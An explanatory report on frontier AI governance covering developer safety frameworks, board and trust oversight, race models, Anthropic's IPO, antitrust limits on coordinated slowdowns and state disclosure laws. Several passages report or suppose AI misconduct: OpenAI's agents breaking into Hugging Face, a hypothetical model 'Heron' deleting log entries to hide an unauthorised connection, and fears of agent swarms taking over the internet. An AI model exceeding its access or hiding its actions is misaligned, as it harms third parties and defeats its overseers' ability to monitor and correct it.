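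Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while others go on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on frontier models. In its post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) also argued that thresholds had proved hard to judge, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might not be able to meet the strictest security requirements without outside help.

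Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much stricter. At the automated research threshold, for example, they call for controls on insiders that would restrict even the chief executive, but Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if its rivals do not.

Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses the lead first. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold, and Anthropic has not announced that any model has. Even for such a model, neither promise would apply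 if Anthropic were level with a rival whose safeguards were poor, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most.

Critics made a similar point at the time. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

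Anthropic responded to some of this criticism in April, stating in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company is free to do that, though, and the old pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's discretion over whether to pause. But the pledge was always weaker than it looked, because the company's board could vote to delete it. OpenAI's pauses also suggest that a developer can stop alone for a few weeks and stay at the frontier, though they are weaker evidence about the open-ended halt that Anthropic's old policy could have required.

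The other companies have similar escape clauses. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind has also written that whether it adopts some measures may depend on what other developers do.

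### Who can overrule management?

Anthropic has an unusual institution called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report and then inform the board and the Trust. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. This requirement is a check on the argument that a company in a race will find most tempting. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and since April 2026 it has had to approve the choice of reviewers. However, it is not fully independent of investors, because a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

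The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company that runs OpenAI's business, and can appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, they secured terms that let the committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. On paper, this is the strongest internal veto at any frontier developer. One weakness is that the Foundation and the company shared most of their board members at the time of the restructuring.

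Google DeepMind has nothing comparable. Its councils consist of Google employees, and the founders of its parent company, Alphabet, hold about half of the shareholder votes.

There is no public record of the Trust or the Foundation's committee blocking a release that management wanted. This is hard to interpret because either body might have persuaded management in private, and executives may avoid proposing releases they expect it to reject.

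The best-known attempt by a board to overrule management failed, though it did not concern a release. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft offered to hire him, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave with him, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but in practice the staff and the largest investor were able to reverse its decision.

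Employees might also use that power to push for caution. Anthropic promises to show each complete risk report to at least 200 of its employees, to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. But a mass resignation is a crude way to stop a launch, and employees who own shares lose money if the launch fails.

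### Do companies keep to their frameworks?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses human abilities. The experts graded how good each company's practices are, so a company that fully followed a weak framework could still score badly. The grades predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's pauses.

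*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, comes closer to measuring whether companies keep their promises. The researchers turned the commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration into a scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. A company that kept a commitment without publishing any evidence got no credit for it, so the scores partly measure openness. The commitments also differed from those in the safety frameworks.

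Much of the detailed evidence about the frameworks comes from the companies. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to provide the safety margin its policy called for. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and changed the policy to allow more time and flexibility. Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review about once a year, which will check whether it followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were right.

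## How do competition and revenue shape release decisions?

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that a careful company that stops alone just falls behind careless ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave a mathematical version of this argument more than a decade earlier.

### A race to build the first AI

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

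A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes slightly more likely to win, but also makes a disaster slightly more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams lowers this level because each team is then less likely to win without the cut, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

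Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak lowers its safety level to catch up. When every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is limited to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.1 and an e of 1, its safety level is 0.1 and a disaster is 90% likely.

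Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak team less likely to win. The paper recommends reducing enmity and encouraging teams to merge. Halving enmity, for example, cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

Frontier developers know a lot about each other because outsiders test their models soon after launch. In September 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were tied on the Artificial Analysis index. The theoretical model predicts that a developer tied for the lead takes no precautions, yet OpenAI began its second pause and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra that month.

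The prediction probably fails because the model has one race with one winner. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, and the runner-up still earns billions. The model also assumes that safety always slows development, but an AI system that stays within its instructions is often a better product. The model is too optimistic about disasters, however, because each team counts a disaster as a total loss, whereas a real developer might survive one whose victims are mostly other people.

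### When does it pay to wait?

In this example with invented numbers, Larkfield can launch Heron now or spend another month testing it. The extra month would cost Larkfield $400 million in lost business, but would cut the chance that Heron causes $50 billion of harm by two percentage points. Waiting would therefore prevent $1 billion of harm on average.

Waiting would cost Larkfield $400 million and avoid $1 billion in harm, so it gains by waiting only if it would have to pay for more than 40% of that harm. If it would have to pay for only a tenth, waiting would save it $100 million, so it launches.

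If Larkfield's rivals also wait a month, fewer customers leave and the delay costs Larkfield only $80 million. Larkfield then waits even if it bears just a tenth of the harm, because the break-even share falls to 8%. So either liability, which raises Larkfield's share of the harm, or coordination, which makes delay cheaper, can be enough to change the decision.

Liability stops deterring a launch when the developer cannot pay the damages. If Larkfield's assets and insurance come to $5 billion, a court can hold it responsible for the full $50 billion and still collect only a tenth. Larkfield would then launch, as it would if the law made it responsible for only a tenth.

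Coordination fails if a rival breaks the agreement, because the cost of waiting goes back up to $400 million. Even suspecting that a rival will defect can be enough to make Larkfield release. If Larkfield bears 10% of the harm, it will wait only if it thinks the chance of a defection is below about 6%. If it bears 30%, that threshold rises to about 69%. Liability therefore makes an agreement much more likely to survive suspicion. A defector may also cause the same harm with its own model, in which case Larkfield's delay prevents less harm than it seemed to.

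### What a month is worth to a real developer

For a company the size of Anthropic, $400 million a month is a reasonable guess. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). That is nearly $7 billion a month, of which $400 million is about 6%. A delayed launch would not stop sales of existing models, but it could slow revenue growth.

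Anthropic also has bills that it must pay even if it delays a launch. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so it needs its revenue to keep rising.

No developer stays ahead for long. The record holder on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed 12 times, and developers have held the top position for less than four months on average. Delaying a release by a month could use up a quarter of that time.

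Falling behind competitors seems to hurt sales. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and attributes it partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. OpenAI told investors that its growth accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, citing an anonymous source who spoke to Reuters. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the first account is a commentator's interpretation and the second is OpenAI's pitch to investors.

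### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each in the initial public offering (IPO), for about $81.3 billion, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others bought another $26 billion privately. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million of the shares in the IPO, so about $2 billion went to them and roughly $105 billion to the company, before fees.

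Accounts of Anthropic's listing differ mainly because they count different things. It raised more than the $75 billion that SpaceX initially raised in June, but SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion when its banks sold extra shares, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar securities. By the close of the first day, these figures had risen to $1.3 trillion and $1.8 trillion. Headlines that put the value at $2 trillion used the opening price, which was higher than the closing price.

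A listed company has to publish quarterly results, and its share price reacts within minutes. That could make Anthropic's managers more reluctant to delay a model, but ordinary shareholders have little power to punish them for doing so. The founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on important matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Its report on the IPO filing also quotes a warning to investors that decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

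Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects. According to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the law protects directors who make an informed, disinterested decision. They could therefore delay a launch without much fear of a lawsuit, and the same would probably be true if they went ahead. Only shareholders can sue over neglect of the mission, and they must hold at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. No independent auditor has to check whether the company pursues its mission. OpenAI's charter is stricter on paper, because it requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders, on safety and security issues.

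Public benefit status lets management be careful but does not require it to be. Cornell professor Sarah Kreps says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The prospectus seems more guarded. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also finds that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. The prospectus is probably the better guide to what Anthropic will do, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it.

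Investors bought the shares even though Amodei had spent two months calling for slower progress. Perhaps they accept that safety will cost them money, or don't expect him to slow down.

Anthropic's money makes it easier to hold liable. It could pay the damages from a $50 billion disaster that would bankrupt Larkfield, though perhaps not from one costing hundreds of billions.

### Customers, insurers and staff

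Some commercial pressures favour caution. Anthropic had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, and its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. A business whose copy of Heron breaks into the wrong company's server has a legal problem itself, so it has good reason to want a model that stays within its authorisation. That may help explain why OpenAI advertised this quality in GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for lacking it.

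Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, and they may even prefer fewer safeguards. Kreps asks whether American developers will weaken their safeguards to compete with Chinese open-weight models that answer almost anything.

Insurers could give Larkfield a financial reason to consider harm to strangers by charging it less if it does the extra month of testing. So far they have mostly avoided large AI risks. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several big American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. It also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.6% of the harm in Larkfield's example. Exclusions might still slow adoption, because a hospital that can't insure against Heron's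 mistakes may not buy it.

Competition for staff may matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He calls this a "race to the top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and he has an interest in people believing the story. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice only because they want Anthropic to hire them.

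Employees can also resign publicly. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the warning with making safety concerns mainstream. But a resignation doesn't stop a launch, and rivals can hire a potential replacement as easily as Anthropic can.

### Attempts to slow down together

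In July 2026, employees of several frontier developers, some of them senior, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* quotes their admission of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signers were not a random sample, but they know the pressure firsthand, and their account roughly matches what the race model predicts.

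Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Since the summer, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

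Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, without waiting for its rivals. Letting evaluators in costs far less than delaying a model, so one would also expect this commitment from a company in Larkfield's position.

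Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

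Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that President Trump rejected the idea and called the prospect of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax. But later that month his White House Accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators. Limits on pace made less progress. In November Amodei proposed setting them through legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. That month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the capabilities record.

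### The antitrust obstacle

Even developers that wanted to slow down together would face an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a pact to slow development could count as a limit on output, and that a safety justification probably wouldn't make it legal.

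The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to such justifications. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court ruled that a defence cannot rest on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable.

Regulators have some reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back a technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The agreement did not fix prices, but it resulted in dirtier cars. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites the case as a precedent.

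Developers can still cooperate in many ways. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that sharing information about attacks, vulnerabilities and incidents is usually acceptable, but that discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is much riskier. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. However, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the AI Central newsletter, found no replacement as of July 2026. New guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits, in which a successful plaintiff can recover triple damages.

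Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed one such lawsuit on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company illegally agreed to slow down, which makes the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The case depends largely on whether an essay and a few approving posts amount to an agreement.

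In the example, antitrust law allows the delay that costs Larkfield $400 million but might prohibit the one that would cost it $80 million. A statute requiring every developer to wait would avoid this problem because the companies would not need to make an agreement. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for such a law or for an exemption.

Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between developers or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

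### Does safety talk protect incumbents?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a phrase Law360 used in its headline. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would crush start-ups while established companies could afford them, and that open-weight models may be Anthropic's most threatening competitors.

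A slowdown could also preserve the current ranking of AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He agrees that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but thinks that is a reason not to let the companies regulate themselves.

Other companies' reactions only partly fit the charge that pacing helps incumbents. Meta, which trails the leaders, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown, which is consistent with the charge. But Musk backed Amodei even though his company also trails the leaders.

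The details of Amodei's proposals are a better basis for judging them than his motives. In his November essay he opposed weakening liability and said that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits. He also argued that states should remain free to pass stricter safety laws than the federal government in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would have asked for the opposite. His plan targets frontier companies, and a law could exempt start-ups by setting a minimum level of computing power or revenue.

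These replies work better for legislation than for private agreements. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set a safety threshold among themselves, they also influence when a competitor may launch. Access programmes raise a similar worry. *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an argument that Project Glasswing could break antitrust law, since its members share sensitive information and get a model nobody else can use. The race model doesn't settle the dispute, because the team mergers it supports would reduce the pressure to cut corners by leaving even fewer companies in control.

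## What does American law require of developers?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, and no statute that would make every developer wait to deploy without an agreement among them. Only three states impose duties written specifically for frontier developers. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in 2027.

### Three states, one template

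In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026) and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) outlined a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and the government checks their claims. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which follows this approach.

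New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers, and the final text became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text omits the ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the act also lost third-party audits and whistleblower protections, and that its fines were reduced. In both states, the governor got a ban on dangerous releases removed after legislators had voted for it.

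Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The comparison below uses the text of three state laws: California's *SB 53*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the Illinois penalties.

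| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with full duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus the audit report with redactions |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
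| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Main enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |

A company that only builds products on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A company that trains a large enough model but earns less than $500 million has some duties, including reporting incidents. But California's and New York's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores these duties risks little under either act.

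The computing threshold may become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to match last year's models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General change the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

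### How a company's own rules become law

All three statutes require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies and how it manages risks from using a model internally. The statutes leave the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

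The definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework that no model able to attack networks will launch without the head of safety's approval. If the chief executive launches Heron over her objection, Larkfield has broken the law, and California's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million. She can report the breach to the Attorney General, and Larkfield may not retaliate against her. But if Larkfield promises only that the chief executive will "consider" her advice, the same launch is legal.

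An early dispute was about wording of this kind. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by launching GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyber risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber skill came with long-range autonomy, and that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 allowed the Attorney General to take OpenAI to court over what would otherwise have been an argument about whether the company had kept its word, though it is not clear that he would have won.

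A developer can also change the promise without anyone's consent, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. On a plain reading, Larkfield could delete the approval requirement on Monday, launch Heron on Tuesday and publish the change weeks later. It would still have to publish a launch report summarising its risk assessments, and it could not lie about following its framework.

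Anthropic did not need California's permission to drop its pledge to pause in February 2026, even though SB 53 was already in force. It had written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces.

### Can an official stop a release?

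None of the three statutes expressly lets an official block a launch on safety grounds. The developer must publish its report by the time of launch, but there is no waiting period and nobody in government has to approve the report. Internal use does not count as deployment, so Larkfield's engineers can use Heron before any report appears, though Larkfield must send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

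New York comes closest to requiring a licence. From January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's statement mainly identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and its contacts. The office can demand more information, but the act sets no safety test that a model must pass. The specific fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than Anthropic takes in every two and a half minutes at its October revenue rate.

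California's Attorney General might also be able to enforce SB 53 through the state's unfair competition law, which allows him to ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. A breach of SB 53 could perhaps count as one. SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies intact, but this approach is untested.

### One incident in two states

Suppose Larkfield's engineers in San Francisco and New York are using Heron at work. On Monday 1 March 2027, one of them notices gaps in Heron's activity log. By noon on Tuesday, her team has established that Heron deleted entries to hide an unauthorised internet connection. Nobody was testing Heron for this behaviour, and nobody is hurt.

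Both states treat this as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Larkfield's lawyers decide that it does, because Heron is good at breaking into networks.

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when Larkfield has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. That is probably Tuesday at noon, so the report is due by noon on Friday 5 March. It must include the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use.

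California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that SB 53 does not define the term. If Larkfield discovered the incident when the engineer saw the gaps, its report to the Office of Emergency Services is due on 16 March. If Tuesday's finding counts instead, the report is due on 17 March. New York may therefore learn of Heron's behaviour more than a week before California does, unless New York's officials pass the report on. If Heron's connection had put lives at imminent risk, both states would have required Larkfield to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

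Each office must then review the report. Neither act sets a deadline for the review or lets the office make Larkfield switch Heron off. Public-records laws do not apply to the reports, and even California's legislators may receive redacted versions, according to CalMatters (2025). The public might first learn of the incident from the states' annual reports in January 2028, when Heron could already have been on sale for months. The annual reports will be anonymous and aggregated.

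Some alarming events would trigger no report. A theft of Heron's weights would be reportable only once it resulted in death or bodily injury. It is less clear whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be reportable. It killed nobody and apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. The break-in also happened during an evaluation, and the statutes exclude deception in tests designed to elicit it.

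### Who checks?

The duties in New York and Illinois have not taken effect, so neither state can enforce them yet. In California, there seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53 as of November 2026. The lack of a recorded penalty is weak evidence that companies comply, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

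The agencies started with little in place. In February 2026 the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, had not released an official system for incident reports and listed only contact details. That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building up his office's AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. His examples were chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors and Grok's sexualised images, serious harms that SB 53 does not cover.

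*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats several basic questions about SB 53 as open more than a year after it passed, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The report argues that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small group of experts. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers now works for OpenAI.

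New York may end up better equipped because its office can write rules, consider additional reporting requirements and charge its running costs to the large developers.

Illinois instead relies on auditors. Starting in 2028, each large developer must hire an outside firm every year to check whether the developer has complied with the framework and disclosure rules. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports material deviations and assesses whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

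The audit should catch a company that ignores its own rules. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who has no authority to delay a launch. The audit also measures only compliance with the framework, so a company with weak rules can pass easily. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted to Broadband Breakfast that audits could return to California under its next governor.

### Are disclosure laws worth having?

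Supporters argue that frameworks can keep up with the technology because companies update them. If a legislature had fixed a list of required tests in 2024, developers might now be running obsolete ones. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for this reason. Disclosure also produces evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma much like Collingridge's, which SB 53 is meant to ease by making companies reveal what they know.

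The three laws also bind companies that would otherwise publish nothing. A developer that writes a vague framework or hides a failed test now takes a legal risk, when previously it risked only criticism. The statutes are so similar that a developer is unlikely to write a different framework for each state, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model emerging.

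The main objection is that the laws require what companies had already chosen to do. The leading developers published frameworks before any state required them, as SB 53's own findings acknowledge. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

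The laws may discourage companies from committing to precise safeguards, because a promise to take "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. Companies' lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording. Officials could counter this by insisting on detail, so California's decision about how detailed frameworks must be is very important.

The penalties are tiny for companies of this size. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earns about every six and a half minutes. A month's delay would cost Larkfield $400 million, so the fine alone would not persuade it to wait. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules could cost it much more than the fine in lost customers. The case for these laws is stronger as a way to gather evidence and expose broken promises than as a way to deter a launch.

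### Will Congress override the states?

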